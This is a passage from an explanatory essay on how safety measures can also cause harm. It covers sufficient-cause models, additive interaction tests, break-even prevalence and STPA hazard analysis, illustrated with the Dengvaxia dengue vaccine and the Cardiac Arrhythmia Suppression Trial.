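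The 200 cases exceed the 178 because 22 of those people would have been harmed even without the measure, 20 of them through B. The other two had both A and C, so whichever sufficient cause was complete first harmed them.

Gatto and Campbell (2010), in *Redundant causation from a sufficient cause perspective*, study people who complete more than one sufficient cause. They call this pre-emption when one cause is complete before the other, and over-determination when a shared last component completes both at once, as a crash might complete the routes to harm through the air bag and the cabin. Such overlaps are more common when the routes share a component. In one of their examples, the exposure's route needs one further condition and the rival route needs two others. If each condition is present in 40% of people, 6.4% of exposed people complete both routes. If the rival route instead shares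 the exposure's partner condition and needs only one more, 16% complete both.

Their main example shows how this hides part of a cause's contribution. They imagine 100 people with a gene deletion that can contribute to liver cancer and 100 people identical in every other way. After 12 years, five people with the deletion and three without it have cancer, a risk ratio of 1.7. But the deletion contributed to three of the five cancers. One of those three people would have developed cancer later in the study anyway, through hepatitis C and alcohol, as his counterpart without the deletion did. Only two of the five would have developed cancer when they did without the deletion, so comparing the five with those two gives a ratio of 2.5. Comparing rates per person-year still gives 1.7.

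Final death counts similarly hide part of a safety measure's harm, as with the passenger whose car caught fire after the air bag had killed him. Suzuki distinguishes 24 possible sequences when the routes' completion times are included, compared with four response types, and notes that epidemiologic data generally can't show how many cases an exposure caused or sped up. Suzuki and Yamamoto (2021) add in *Marginal Sufficient Component Cause Model* that researchers can't see differences in completion time until they consider the hidden steps of each mechanism. For an air bag, that might mean reading a crash recorder to find out whether the bag or the lorry reached the passenger first.

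### Different mechanisms can fit the same data

A perfect trial that found a risk of 2.98% with a measure and 10.9% without it would not show whether the measure causes any harm. Those risks occur in the first example, where A held for 2% of people, but they also occur if A never holds, B holds for about 8.2% of people and C for 2.98%. In the first case, a redesign that removed the partner condition would lower the risk with the measure to 1%. In the second, the measure has no harmful route to remove, so the money would be better spent on reducing C.

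Knowing everyone's potential outcomes still wouldn't be enough. VanderWeele and Richardson (2012), in *General theory for interactions in sufficient cause models with dichotomous exposures*, show that some set of sufficient causes can reproduce any pattern of potential outcomes, and that usually several different sets can. Their example is abstract, but a storage tank can stand in for it. Acid corrodes the tank and so does alkali, but if both leak in they neutralise each other. Engineers then fit a divider to contain leaks, and it keeps the acid and the alkali apart. Here are two lists of sufficient causes for corrosion:

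- acid without alkali; alkali without acid; the divider with acid
- acid without alkali; alkali without acid; the divider with alkali

Both lists predict the same result for every combination of divider, acid and alkali. Someone who had only the first list might keep the divider and ban acid from the site, but the next alkali leak would still corrode the tank. Checking whether the absence of a partner condition completes another route, before removing that condition, can prevent this mistake.

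A list of minimal sets may leave out a real mechanism. *Minimal sufficient causation and directed acyclic graphs* (2009) gives an example in which either of two conditions is enough to kill. The same deaths would occur whether there were two mechanisms, one for each condition, or a third that needs both conditions together, but the minimal list includes only the first two. Smoke and heat in a burning building might work like this. Statistical tests can sometimes show that two conditions must act together, but choosing between lists usually requires knowing how the system works.

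### The dispute over the model's usefulness

Some researchers doubt that the model is useful if data can't identify the sufficient causes. *Causal inference based on counterfactuals* concludes that it matters more for clarifying concepts than for drawing inferences. *Causality and the Interpretation of Epidemiologic Evidence* lists the complaint that defining a cause by its components adds needless complexity when the effect grows with the dose. That complaint applies to air bags, because the force of inflation varies by degrees, while each component in the model's circles is either present or absent. The number of patterns to track also grows quickly as factors are added. *On the evolution of concepts* (Pearce and Greenland, 2022) recounts that two yes-or-no factors, instead of one, give 16 response patterns, which Greenland and Poole mapped onto nine types of sufficient cause.

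In a commentary on the paper by Gatto and Campbell, Charlie Poole doubted that redundant causes needed any explanation deeper than potential outcomes, and he found the liver cancer example too unrealistic to be useful. Gatto, Campbell and Schwartz (2010), in *Author's response to Poole, C. Commentary*, replied that potential outcomes show that the two risk ratios differ, but not what makes the gap large or small. The size of the gap depends on how common the component causes are and which routes share them. VanderWeele (2017), in *The Continuing Need for the Sufficient Cause Model Today*, and Suzuki and Yamamoto also defend the sufficient cause model.

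Poole's objection is sound for a regulator judging a measure in the population that researchers tested, because the regulator can compare 2.98% with 10.9% without knowing about A. But an engineer trying to reduce the 2.98% needs to know about A, and so does anyone who wants to use the measure where A may be more common.

### Using STPA to find candidates for A

Engineers can look for A in a real system using System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method for finding hazards. It is based on the idea that accidents can arise from the way parts interact, even if no part has failed. For example, one rental company's anti-theft device disabled any car that moved with its engine off, so it immobilised cars on ferries.

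*STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) sets out four steps. Analysts first name the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. They then draw the control structure, which shows who or what controls each process and what feedback the controller receives. Next they look for unsafe control actions, and finally work out the scenarios that could produce them.

The third step is the useful one for finding A. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, define an unsafe control action as one that will lead to a hazard in a particular context and a worst-case environment. A control action can be unsafe in four ways:

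- The controller doesn't give it.
- The controller gives it.
- The controller gives it too early, too late or in the wrong order.
- It stops too soon or goes on too long.

Leveson and Thomas insist that analysts state the context whenever they call an action unsafe, because engineers would never build in an action that was always unsafe. In their example of an aircraft's automatic brakes, withholding braking is unsafe as the aircraft rolls along the runway after landing, and braking is unsafe during a normal take-off. The landing belongs to B, because the brakes remove a danger there, and the take-off is a candidate for A.

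An automatic lock on the street door of a block of flats is a simple example. At night, a controller sends current to an electromagnet that holds the door shut. When a smoke detector goes off, the controller cuts the current. The harm is death or injury to a resident, and the alternative is a door with no lock. The only control action is holding the door shut.

| How holding the door can be unsafe | Context | Where it belongs |
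|---|---|---|
| Not given | A violent intruder tries the door | B |
| Given | A fire has started and residents have no other way out | A |
| Given too early | The magnet switches on before the last residents have left a burning building | A |
| Given too late | The magnet switches on after an intruder has slipped in | B |
| Goes on too long | The controller waits for a second detector while smoke fills the lobby | A |
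| Stops too soon | An intruder sets off a false alarm from outside | B |

In the rows marked B, the lock fails to protect the residents, and they are no better off than with an ordinary door. The rows marked A describe people who would have walked out through an ordinary door. Two of the A rows are about timing, and they are easy to miss for someone who asks only whether the door should be locked or unlocked in a fire.

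The fourth step is to explain how the controller could keep the door locked in a fire. Leveson and Thomas group the reasons into failures of the controller, flaws in its rules, unsafe commands from another controller and an inaccurate model of the situation. They also include cases where the controller acts correctly but the equipment doesn't carry out the command. The detector may be on the wrong floor, the program may treat a single signal as a fault, or the relay may stick when the controller signals it to cut the current. Each scenario adds a slice to a circle that includes a fire, people behind the door, no other exit and a magnet that stays on. Preventing any one of these would block this route to harm, and most ways of doing so leave the lock in place against intruders.

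STPA gives no values for a or b. Leveson and Thomas describe it as a worst-case method, so analysts keep an unsafe action on the list however unlikely it is and whatever safeguards already exist. This helps them find possible routes to harm, but they can't tell from the list whether the lock does more harm than good. Suppose, using invented figures, that over ten years in one building the chance of a fire in which somebody needs that door is 1 in 1,000, and the chance of a violent intruder whom only the lock would stop is 1 in 2,000. If the lock isn't connected to the smoke detector, a is twice b and the lock raises the risk. If it is connected and the connection works in 19 fires out of 20, a falls to 1 in 20,000, a tenth of b, and the lock lowers the risk.

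Analysts can't be sure how complete such a list will be. Leveson and Thomas report that in many comparisons STPA found every scenario that older methods found and many more, but they are teaching their own method. They also call the four categories of unsafe action provably complete, but analysts could still fail to think of every context. In *STAMP/STPA informed characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) adapt the method to systems that contain AI. They expect harm to be possible in these systems even when every component behaves exactly as intended, and they supply prompts to help analysts think of causes specific to AI.

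Any remedy the analysis suggests needs to be analyzed in the same way. For the door, the obvious remedy is a button on the inside that cuts the current directly, which would let residents out even if the controller wrongly kept the door locked. But pressing the button is a new control action, and it is unsafe when an intruder breaks the glass and reaches through to press it.

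## Finding the conditions that turn protection into harm

A hazard analysis gives engineers a list of conditions in which a measure might do harm, such as a fire behind a locked door. To find out whether one of these conditions reverses the measure's effect, they need to know the risk with neither the measure nor the condition, with each alone, and with both.

| | Without the measure | With the measure | Effect of the measure |
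|---|---|---|---|
| Condition absent | 10% | 2% | −8 points |
| Condition present | 12% | 30% | +18 points |

The measure prevents four fifths of the harm when the condition is absent and more than doubles it when the condition is present. This is a crossover interaction, which *A Tutorial on Interaction* (VanderWeele and Knol, 2014) also calls a "qualitative" one. Without the measure, the condition raises the risk only from 10% to 12%, so accident records from before the measure was introduced would give almost no warning of this reversal.

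The condition can also be the lack of something. One dengue vaccine, for example, protects children who have already had dengue but raises the risk of severe illness in those who haven't.

### How common the condition has to be

Let p be the share of people who have the condition. If everyone gets the measure, the average effect in percentage points is:

average effect = (1 − p) × (−8) + p × 18 = −8 + 26p

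This is zero when p is 8/26, or about 31%. Above that break-even prevalence, the measure raises the risk in the population as a whole. For any crossover interaction of this kind:

break-even prevalence = fall without the condition ÷ (fall without it + rise with it)

| Share with the condition | Risk if nobody has the measure | Risk if everybody has it | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10.2% | 4.8% | −5.4 points |
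| 20% | 10.4% | 7.6% | −2.8 points |
| 31% | 10.6% | 10.6% | 0 |
| 50% | 11.0% | 16.0% | +5.0 points |

A trial in a population where 10% have the condition would show that the measure more than halves the risk. In a population where 50% have it, the same measure would raise the risk by nearly half. Researchers who hadn't recorded the condition in the trial would have no reason to expect this difference.

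Even when prevalence is below 31%, the measure increases risk for people with the condition. Among 10,000 people, 1,000 of whom have the condition, the measure adds 180 harms in that group and prevents 720 in the other 9,000. The same four risks are useful for deciding whether to screen people for the condition first.

The relevant figure is the condition's prevalence among people who get the measure, which may be higher than in the general population. People with the condition have a slightly higher risk without the measure, so a manager with a limited supply might give it to them first, even though they are the people it harms.

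The measure may also make the condition more common, for instance if the condition is a risky habit and people feel protected. Suppose 20% of people have the habit without the measure and 35% have it with the measure. The risk then rises from 10.4% to 11.8%, even though the original prevalence of 20% was well below the break-even point.

### Why to subtract risks instead of dividing them

Additive interaction means that the effect of the measure, as a difference between risks, depends on whether the condition is present. Its size is the difference between the two effects, which we can also write using all four risks:

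additive interaction = risk(both) − risk(measure only) − risk(condition only) + risk(neither)

In the example, that is 30 − 2 − 12 + 10, or 26 points. The formula for the average effect contains the same 26, so every 10-point rise in prevalence makes that effect 2.6 points worse.

Researchers often report ratios instead. In the example, the measure multiplies the risk by 0.2 when the condition is absent and by 2.5 when it is present. These ratios show that the effect reverses, but not how many people come to harm. Suppose a measure halves the risk without a condition and doubles it with the condition. The break-even prevalence could be almost anything:

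| Risk before the measure, condition absent | Risk before the measure, condition present | Fall without the condition | Rise with the condition | Break-even prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 5 points | 10 points | 33% |
| 1% | 20% | 0.5 points | 20 points | 2.4% |
| 20% | 1% | 10 points | 1 point | 91% |

Whether a measure raises or lowers the risk in a given group doesn't depend on whether risks are compared as ratios or differences. But VanderWeele notes that an interaction can be present on one scale and absent on the other, or positive on one and negative on the other. Pearce and Greenland give hypothetical lung cancer risks per 1,000 people: 1 with neither smoking nor asbestos, 5 with asbestos only, 10 with smoking only and 35 with both. Smoking adds 30 cases per 1,000 among people exposed to asbestos and 9 among those who aren't, so a programme with a limited number of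 places would prevent more cancers by helping asbestos workers to stop smoking. Comparing ratios makes smoking seem to matter less for asbestos workers, because it multiplies their risk by seven and the risk of unexposed people by ten.

This is why epidemiologists usually prefer differences for practical decisions. *Choosing Statistical Models to Assess Biological Interaction* (Thompson and Zhao, 2020) quotes the STROBE statement, a guideline for reporting observational studies, which describes a consensus that the additive scale is more appropriate for public health and clinical decisions.

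### The sixteen response types for two factors

With two factors, each person has four potential outcomes instead of two: one with both factors, one with each factor alone and one with neither. Each outcome is either harm or no harm, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 response types. *Contrasting Theories of Interaction in Epidemiology and Toxicology* (Howard and Webster, 2012) lists them all. They are easier to follow as pairs of the four familiar types, because each person has one type when the condition is absent and one when it is present. Each cell in this table shows when a person with that pair of types is harmed.

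| Type when the condition is absent | Immune when it is present | Harmed when it is present | Saved when it is present | Doomed when it is present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immune | Never | Both | Condition only | Condition only; both |
| Harmed | Measure only | Measure only; both | Measure only; condition only | All except neither |
| Saved | Neither | Neither; both | Neither; condition only | All except measure only |
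| Doomed | Neither; measure only | All except condition only | All except both | Always |

In six of the sixteen types, the measure has the same effect whether or not the condition is present. Four are on the diagonal from top left to bottom right. The other two are at the top right and bottom left, where the measure has no effect and the condition alone determines the outcome. In the remaining ten types, predicting the measure's effect on a person requires knowing whether that person has the condition.

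If everyone belonged to one of the six types, the additive interaction would be zero, so any other value shows that some people belong to the other ten. Howard and Webster warn that a zero doesn't show that nobody does, because interactive types can cancel out. In Pearce and Greenland's example of two people, one comes to harm if he has either factor or both, and the other only if he has both. The risk is 0% with neither factor, 50% with each alone and 100% with both, so the additive interaction is zero. The same risks would result if one person reacted only to the first factor and the other only to the second.

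### How Miettinen's definitions changed

The sixteen types became part of a debate about what it means for two causes to depend on each other. Miettinen (1982), in *Causal and preventive interdependence*, defined synergism as the existence of cases in which both factors are needed for the effect, and antagonism as the ability of at least one factor to block what the other would do alone. Pearce and Greenland, in their history of the debate, consider his analysis thoughtful but describe two problems that Greenland and Poole (1988) found in it in *Invariants and noninvariants in the concept of interdependent effects*.

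One problem is that the definitions of synergism and antagonism depend on how researchers label the factors. Consider a driver who dies only if he speeds without a seat belt. If the factors are "speeding" and "no belt", this is synergism, because both are needed for his death. If they are "speeding" and "belt", the same case is antagonism, because the belt would block the effect of speeding. This matters for safety measures because researchers can equally well define the factor as having the measure or lacking it. Pearce and Greenland accept that the direction is clear in some cases, such as a virus and a vaccine, but in others, such as a comparison of men and women, neither category is the natural starting point.

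The other problem is people whom either factor alone would harm. Suppose two factors each harm 10% of people who would otherwise be safe. Together they harm 20% if they affect different people, but only 10% if they affect the same ones. Miettinen therefore thought that a range of joint risks was consistent with independence, and that even a very large study couldn't establish independence unless researchers knew how much the two groups overlap. Greenland and Poole instead counted the overlap as antagonism, because whichever factor acts first causes the harm before the other can. By their definition, independent factors have additive effects, so only the 20% is consistent with independence.

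Miettinen also argued that anyone deciding whether to combine two exposures needs to know only the risks and doesn't need a theory of how the exposures depend on each other. That still seems right for that decision, but someone who wants to redesign a measure to stop it doing harm needs to know whether the condition is part of the cause.

### Testing whether the measure and the condition act together

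In the opening example, comparing 30% with 12% shows that the measure harms at least 18 in 100 people who have the condition. It doesn't show that the condition contributes to that harm, since the measure might have harmed some of them even without the condition. VanderWeele and Robins (2008), in *Empirical and counterfactual conditions for sufficient cause interactions*, derived a test for such a contribution that doesn't assume monotonicity, and VanderWeele and Richardson extended it to any number of factors.

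The reasoning takes only subtraction. Imagine 100 people who could experience all four situations. With both the measure and the condition, 30 of them come to harm. At most 2 of those 30 would also come to harm with the measure alone, and at most 12 with the condition alone. That leaves at least 16 who come to harm with both but with neither factor alone. In general, such people must exist if:

risk(both) − risk(measure only) − risk(condition only) > 0

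A positive result means that every list of sufficient causes that fits these people's potential outcomes must include a cause containing both the measure and the condition, even though different lists can often fit the same facts, as the acid and alkali tank showed. It also means that removing the condition would protect these people while letting them keep the measure.

The test doesn't quite show that anyone comes to harm only when both factors are present. Some of the 16 might also come to harm with neither. Imagine a poisoned patient whom either of two antidotes would save, but the antidotes inactivate each other. He dies with both and he dies with neither. To exclude people like him, we have to subtract the risk with neither factor as well:

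30 − 2 − 12 − 10 = 6

So at least 6 in 100 are harmed only when both are present. If the condition never protects anyone, the extra subtraction is unnecessary and the figure is at least 16 in 100. That assumption is often reasonable. For example, sitting closer to an air bag probably wouldn't protect anyone from it.

A negative result does not settle whether the measure causes harm. If the risk with both were 13% instead of 30%, the measure would still raise the risk for people with the condition, from 12% to 13%, but the test result would be 13 − 2 − 12 = −1. The result is positive only when the rise among people with the condition is larger than the risk with the measure alone. The test is therefore most useful for measures that work very well when the condition is absent.

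It also treats each person's four outcomes as fixed. If chance plays a part, a positive result shows only that, for at least some people, the probability of harm with both factors is greater than the sum of the probabilities with each factor alone.

### Why the easier test is unsuitable

If researchers assume that neither factor ever prevents the harm in anyone, they can use an easier test. VanderWeele and Richardson show that any additive interaction above zero then proves that some people are harmed only when both factors are present. The example scores 26 points on this test instead of 16, and many weaker interactions would also pass.

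But a protective measure does prevent harm in some people, so the easier test can produce false alarms. Suppose the risk of dying in a house fire is 10% with no equipment, 4% with a sprinkler, 4% with an extinguisher and 2% with both. The additive interaction is 2 − 4 − 4 + 10, or 4 percentage points. By the easier test, the combination kills some people who would have survived with either device alone. Yet the same figures could arise if the devices never killed anyone and 4% of people would die with neither device but survive with either one. The test that doesn't assume monotonicity gives 2 − 4 − 4 = −6, which doesn't support any conclusion about joint harm.

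Researchers could make the opposite assumption, that the measure never harms anyone. *Assessing Additive Interactions between Protective Factors* (Nova, Fazia and Bernardinelli, 2024) assumes this for both treatments in a pair. If the comparison is also fair, an extra benefit from combining the treatments shows that some people are protected only by having both. The assumption is sensible for studying how well two drugs work together, but not for studying whether the combination is dangerous.

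### Measures that protect separately and harm together

A safety measure can become harmful when it is combined with another safety measure. Suppose the risk is 10% with no measures, 4% with measure A, 5% with measure B and 15% with both. Trials that compared each measure with nothing would show that each one reduces risk, and a regulator might approve both. But adding B to a system that already has A would raise the risk from 4% to 15%.

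Each measure has its own break-even prevalence. Giving A to everyone raises the total risk if more than 6/16 (37.5%) of them already have B. Giving B to everyone raises it if more than 5/16 (about 31%) already have A. A new measure may therefore go from protective to harmful as an older one spreads, even if its design stays the same. To detect this, researchers would have to test the new measure on people who already have the old one.

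The test without monotonicity gives 15 − 4 − 5 = 6, so at least 6 in 100 people would be harmed with both measures but not with either one alone. The stricter version gives 15 − 4 − 5 − 10 = −4, so all 6 could be like the patient with the two antidotes, who was already in danger and would have been saved by either measure if the other hadn't interfered. The comparison with no measures is more worrying because the risk rises from 10% to 15%. At least 5 in 100 people would therefore be safe with no measures but harmed with both, although one of the measures alone might have harmed some of them.

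Pearce and Greenland think this pattern is easy to find in medicine, where drugs that each prevent adverse events can raise the risk in some patients who take them together. They also mention Miettinen's example of the reverse. A drug that makes the blood too acidic and one that makes it too alkaline can each kill when taken alone, but a careful combination of the two might be harmless.

Toxicologists would want to know whether the two measures do the same thing. Howard and Webster describe a thought experiment in which somebody takes two doses of one substance and treats them as two different drugs. If harm increases faster than the dose, the two doses together do more harm than the sum of what each would do alone, so epidemiologists would find an interaction between a drug and itself. Two different drugs that both lower blood pressure could also make a patient so faint that he falls, and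 the test for interaction could be positive. But a double dose of either drug might do the same. The remedy would then be to limit the total dose, because banning that one pair would leave other pairs just as dangerous.

### Small samples

In a trial divided equally among the four combinations of measure and condition, detecting an interaction takes four times as many people as detecting an average effect of the same size. This is because the standard error of the additive interaction is twice that of the effect averaged over people with and without the condition.

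The problem is worse if the condition is rare. Suppose 1,000 people take part in a trial of the measure from the opening example, and 10% of them have the condition. If half of those 100 people get the measure, the researchers can expect 15 harms among them and 6 among the other 50. That is a rise of 18 percentage points, but with a 95% confidence interval from about 2 to 34. If only 5% of participants have the condition, the interval includes zero, even though the measure more than doubles their risk.

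Real interactions are usually much smaller than that. Nova and colleagues reanalysed seven trials of statins and blood-pressure drugs, with 27,020 participants. Major cardiovascular events occurred in 4.1% of people who took neither drug, in 3.3% and 3.9% of those who took only one, and in 2.7% of those who took both. Combining the drugs seemed to prevent four more events per 1,000 people than the sum of their separate effects, but the confidence interval included zero. In Nova and colleagues' simulations, even 30,000 people were too few to give an 80% chance of detecting an interaction about a tenth the size of the original risk.

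Examining several conditions together leaves fewer people in each group. VanderWeele and Richardson discuss a bladder cancer study of 215 patients and 191 people without the disease. Smoking and two genetic variants divide them into eight groups, and the comparison group contains only 6 patients and 13 others. The estimated odds of cancer are 6.3 times as high for people with all three factors as for the comparison group, but the interval runs from 2.0 to 20.3.

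### Conditions that nobody measured

Randomly assigning a measure makes it fair to compare people with and without the measure, but not people with and without the condition. Suppose an emergency shutdown system causes accidents at old plants and prevents them at new ones. The condition that makes the system harmful might actually be a type of valve that is common in old plants. The break-even calculation would still work for plants with the same mix of valves and ages as those studied. But an owner who concluded that age was the cause might turn off the system at an old plant without that valve, or trust it at a new plant that has it. The test for joint causes requires a fair comparison for both factors, so researchers must also adjust for anything that affects both the condition and the harm.

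Discovering another condition later doesn't necessarily overturn a positive result. VanderWeele and Richardson prove that the result still holds when researchers add other factors, provided that neither the measure nor the original condition influences them. It may not hold if the new factor is a step between the causes and the harm. Suppose an abrupt shutdown and an old valve together produce a pressure surge, and the surge alone causes the accident. Once the surge is in the list of causes, the shutdown and the valve are no longer needed there. Discovering this would be useful, because engineers could block the surge and keep both the shutdown system and the valve.

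### Searching through many subgroups

Researchers who don't know which condition to look for may test every characteristic they recorded. Suppose the measure has the same effect on everyone, and they test whether its effect varies with each of 20 unrelated characteristics, with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time. The chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

Looking for groups in which the measure seems to do harm is even less reliable. Imagine a trial of 2,000 people in which the measure halves everyone's risk, from 10% to 5%. The researchers divide the participants into 20 groups of 100, with 50 people in each group receiving the measure. Each group has a 12% chance of having more people harmed with the measure than without it, simply by luck. On average, two or three of the 20 groups will appear to show a reversal, and there is a 93% chance that at least one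 will.

A common correction is to divide the 5% threshold by the number of tests, so each of 20 tests has to reach 0.25%. This prevents most false alarms but can hide a real danger. In the trial of 1,000 people above, a rise of 18 points would occur by chance about 2% of the time if the measure had no effect on people with the condition. That result meets the 5% threshold but not the 0.25% one. If a hazard analysis had led the researchers to test only that condition, they could have used the 5% threshold and found the reversal. When a wide search suggests that a measure harms a group, researchers need to check the result in a new trial with enough people from that group.

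## Worked cases from public health

The first sign that Sanofi Pasteur's dengue vaccine, Dengvaxia, could do harm came from a subgroup in its trials. Vaccinated children aged 2 to 5 went to hospital with dengue more often than children of the same age who had received a placebo. Age was probably only a proxy for whether a child had already had dengue. The vaccine was dangerous to children who had never had dengue, and small children are the least likely to have had it.

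### Dengvaxia and earlier infection

Four related mosquito-borne viruses cause dengue. *State of the Art on Vaccine Development Against Dengue Infection* counts 35,146 children aged 2 to 16 in the three main trials of the vaccine Dengvaxia, which took place in Asia and Latin America. The researchers gave two-thirds of the children three doses of the vaccine and the rest a placebo. But they took blood before vaccination from only a limited number of participants, so for most children they didn't know whether the child had already had dengue.

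Sridhar and colleagues (2018), in *Effect of Dengue Serostatus on Dengue Vaccine Safety and Efficacy*, used blood taken in month 13 and other data to estimate which children had had dengue before the trial. Dengvaxia is a yellow fever vaccine virus with the outer proteins of the dengue viruses, so it shouldn't produce antibodies against NS1, another dengue protein. A child who had those antibodies had probably been infected with dengue. Some children were probably misclassified, because a child who first caught dengue during those 13 months could also test positive. Sanofi Pasteur funded the study.

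The table gives the share of children who went to hospital with confirmed dengue within five years. The hazard ratio is the rate of hospitalisation with the vaccine divided by the rate without it.

| | Vaccine | Placebo | Effect of the vaccine | Hazard ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ages 2–16, never infected | 3.06% | 1.87% | +1.19 points | 1.75 (1.14–2.70) |
| Ages 2–16, previously infected | 0.75% | 2.47% | −1.72 points | 0.32 (0.23–0.45) |
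| Ages 9–16, never infected | 1.57% | 1.09% | +0.48 points | 1.41 (0.74–2.68) |
| Ages 9–16, previously infected | 0.38% | 1.88% | −1.50 points | 0.21 (0.14–0.31) |

This is a crossover interaction. The evidence of benefit is strong at all ages, but the evidence of harm is weaker among older children. The interval for ages 9 to 16 includes 1, so those figures alone don't establish that the vaccine raised the risk for anyone.

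A plausible mechanism makes the harm easier to believe. People who have had dengue exactly once have the highest risk of severe disease the next time they are infected, and the risk is lower after two or more infections, according to DiazGranados, Langevin and colleagues (2021), in *CYD Tetravalent Dengue Vaccine Performance by Baseline Immune Profile*. The usual explanation is antibody-dependent enhancement, in which antibodies from the first infection attach to a different dengue virus without disabling it and help it enter the cells where it multiplies.

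The vaccine may act on the immune system much like a mild infection. In a child who has never had dengue, it would replace the first infection, so the first real infection would behave like a second one. In a child who has had dengue once, the next real infection would behave like a third. The figures for ages 9 to 16 fit this account fairly well. Vaccination raised the risk for never-infected children from 1.09% to 1.57%, closer to the 1.88% among unvaccinated children who had already had dengue.

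The harmful route therefore has at least three component causes: the vaccine, no earlier dengue, and a natural dengue infection after vaccination. That infection may not occur for years, so a short trial could miss the harm. *The Impact of the Newly Licensed Dengue Vaccine in Endemic Countries* reports an early warning from the fourth year of one trial, when 12 vaccinated children aged 9 to 11 were hospitalized with dengue, compared with 3 in the control group. The vaccinated group was twice as large, so its hospitalization rate was about double. The numbers are small, but they suggested that a minimum age of nine would not exclude everyone at risk.

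The five-year window may also exaggerate the harm. Where dengue is common, an unvaccinated child will probably have a first infection and then a more dangerous second one. If the proposed mechanism is right, the vaccine may have brought forward some illnesses that would have happened anyway. Over a longer study period, those children would count as doomed instead of harmed.

### How many children must have had dengue already

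The break-even calculation shows where vaccinating everybody would do more harm than good. For ages 2 to 16, the vaccine raises total hospitalisations if the share of children who have already had dengue is below:

1.19 ÷ (1.19 + 1.72) = 41%

For ages 9 to 16, the same calculation gives 24%. Neither figure is precise. Varying only the hazard ratio for never-infected children across its interval moves the threshold for ages 2 to 16 from roughly 13% to 65%. A health ministry in a country where half the children have had dengue couldn't be confident that vaccinating all of them would reduce hospitalisations.

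In the Philippines, the share was probably well above the threshold. More than 700,000 children had received a dose in a government mass vaccination campaign by the time Sanofi announced the danger in November 2017 (Connecticut Public, 2017). The government then suspended the campaign. *Estimating the proportion of vaccine-induced hospitalized dengue cases among Dengvaxia vaccinees* puts the final number of vaccinated children at 830,000 and assumes that 15% of them, about 125,000, had never had dengue. Given the trial's relative risks, the vaccine would prevent about 18 hospitalisations for each one it caused, and about 10 severe cases for each severe case it caused.

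We can check the first ratio against the table. If the risks for ages 9 to 16 applied, the vaccine would prevent about 10,600 hospitalisations among the previously infected children and cause about 600 among those not previously infected. It would therefore reduce hospitalisations overall, which would make the population claim false, though the group claim would still be true. But nobody had tested the children beforehand, so parents couldn't tell which group their child was in.

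Even a reliable test wouldn't have shown which hospitalisations the vaccine caused. If the estimated risks are accurate, at least 31% (1 − 1.09/1.57) of the never-infected children aged 9 to 16 who were vaccinated and went to hospital would have avoided hospital if they had not been vaccinated.

According to Tsai and Dzintars in *Dengue vaccine*, the World Health Organization responded by advising vaccination for people with a laboratory-confirmed earlier infection, aged 9 to 45 or 9 to 60 depending on the national licence. This removes the partner condition, having had no earlier infection, from the vaccinated population. Regulators in the United States and the European Union also required proof of earlier infection.

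Dengvaxia has since left the market. Sanofi announced in 2024 that it would stop production because of low demand. The CDC's *Dengue Vaccines*, updated in September 2026, lists the vaccine as no longer available in the United States. The European Medicines Agency's *Dengvaxia* records that the European Commission withdrew the vaccine's authorisation in October 2025 at the company's request, for commercial reasons. The Philippines had revoked the vaccine's registration, and *CA rejects Dengvaxia maker's plea to review voiding of FDA license* (2024) reports that an appeals court refused to reopen the case.

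A newer vaccine, Qdenga, has not shown the same reversal. In its main trial, it reduced hospitalisations by 91% among previously infected participants and by 88% among never-infected participants, according to *Efficacy, Immunogenicity, Safety, and Evidence Independence of CYD-TDV and TAK-003 Dengue Vaccines*. Dengvaxia's harm therefore seems to come from how that vaccine works rather than from vaccinating never-infected people against dengue in general.

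### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

Researchers could see Dengvaxia's harm in hospital admissions once they divided the children correctly. But doctors who prescribed the heart drugs encainide and flecainide in the 1980s judged them by their effect on a patient's electrocardiogram.

Many people have extra, irregular heartbeats after a heart attack. Echt, Liebson and colleagues (1991) explain in their trial report, *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo*, that these beats are a risk factor for cardiac death and that doctors often treated them with drugs. It seemed reasonable to expect that suppressing the beats would prevent deaths, but earlier trials had been too small to test this.

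The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) did test it in patients who had recently had a heart attack, had weakened hearts, and had few or no symptoms from their extra beats. Everyone first took the drugs without blinding, and the researchers kept the patients in whom at least one drug suppressed 80–90% of the irregular beats, according to 2 Minute Medicine. They then randomly assigned 1,498 of them to continue with a drug that worked for them or to take a placebo, so the alternative was no antiarrhythmic drug. The main harm was death or cardiac arrest caused by an abnormal rhythm.

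The researchers stopped this part of the trial early because too many people taking the drugs were dying. NEJM Journal Watch (1991) reports the deaths after an average of ten months, and Wiki Journal Club reports the rates of arrhythmic death or cardiac arrest.

| | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 755 | 743 |
| Deaths from any cause | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |
| Arrhythmic death or cardiac arrest | 5.7% | 2.2% |

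The drugs raised the risk of death by 4.8 percentage points (95% interval about 2.5 to 7.2), or one extra death for every 21 patients treated. The population claim is true here, unlike in the case of Dengvaxia in the Philippines. It follows that the drugs killed at least 4.8% of the patients who took them, and that at least 58% of the deaths in the drug group would not have happened during the trial without the drugs.

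### Why success on a surrogate hid the harm

A surrogate outcome is something researchers measure in place of the harm they care about, usually because it is quicker or easier to observe. In this case it was the number of extra beats. The drugs had suppressed these beats in every patient before the comparison began, so a failure to do so can't explain the deaths.

One weakness of the surrogate is that it can predict death without causing it. A scar in the heart muscle may produce both extra beats and fatal rhythms. A drug that removes the extra beats but leaves the scar might then improve the recording without making the patient safer.

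That would explain why a drug had no effect, but these drugs killed people, so they must also have caused harm through a separate path. The usual explanation is that they slow the electrical signals that make the heart contract. In damaged muscle, a slowed signal can circle back and set off a fatal rhythm. This fits the finding that abnormal rhythms caused two thirds of the deaths.

Like the contraceptive pill, such a drug can both prevent and cause the same harm in one patient. Suppose, with invented figures, that suppressing the extra beats prevented death in 1% of patients while slowed signals killed 5.8%. The net effect would be the 4.8-point rise in deaths seen in the trial, yet the recordings would show only the suppression. In terms of the three conditions from the hazard analysis, the surrogate was at best evidence about B, the danger that the drug removes, and gave no information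 about A, the condition in which the drug kills.

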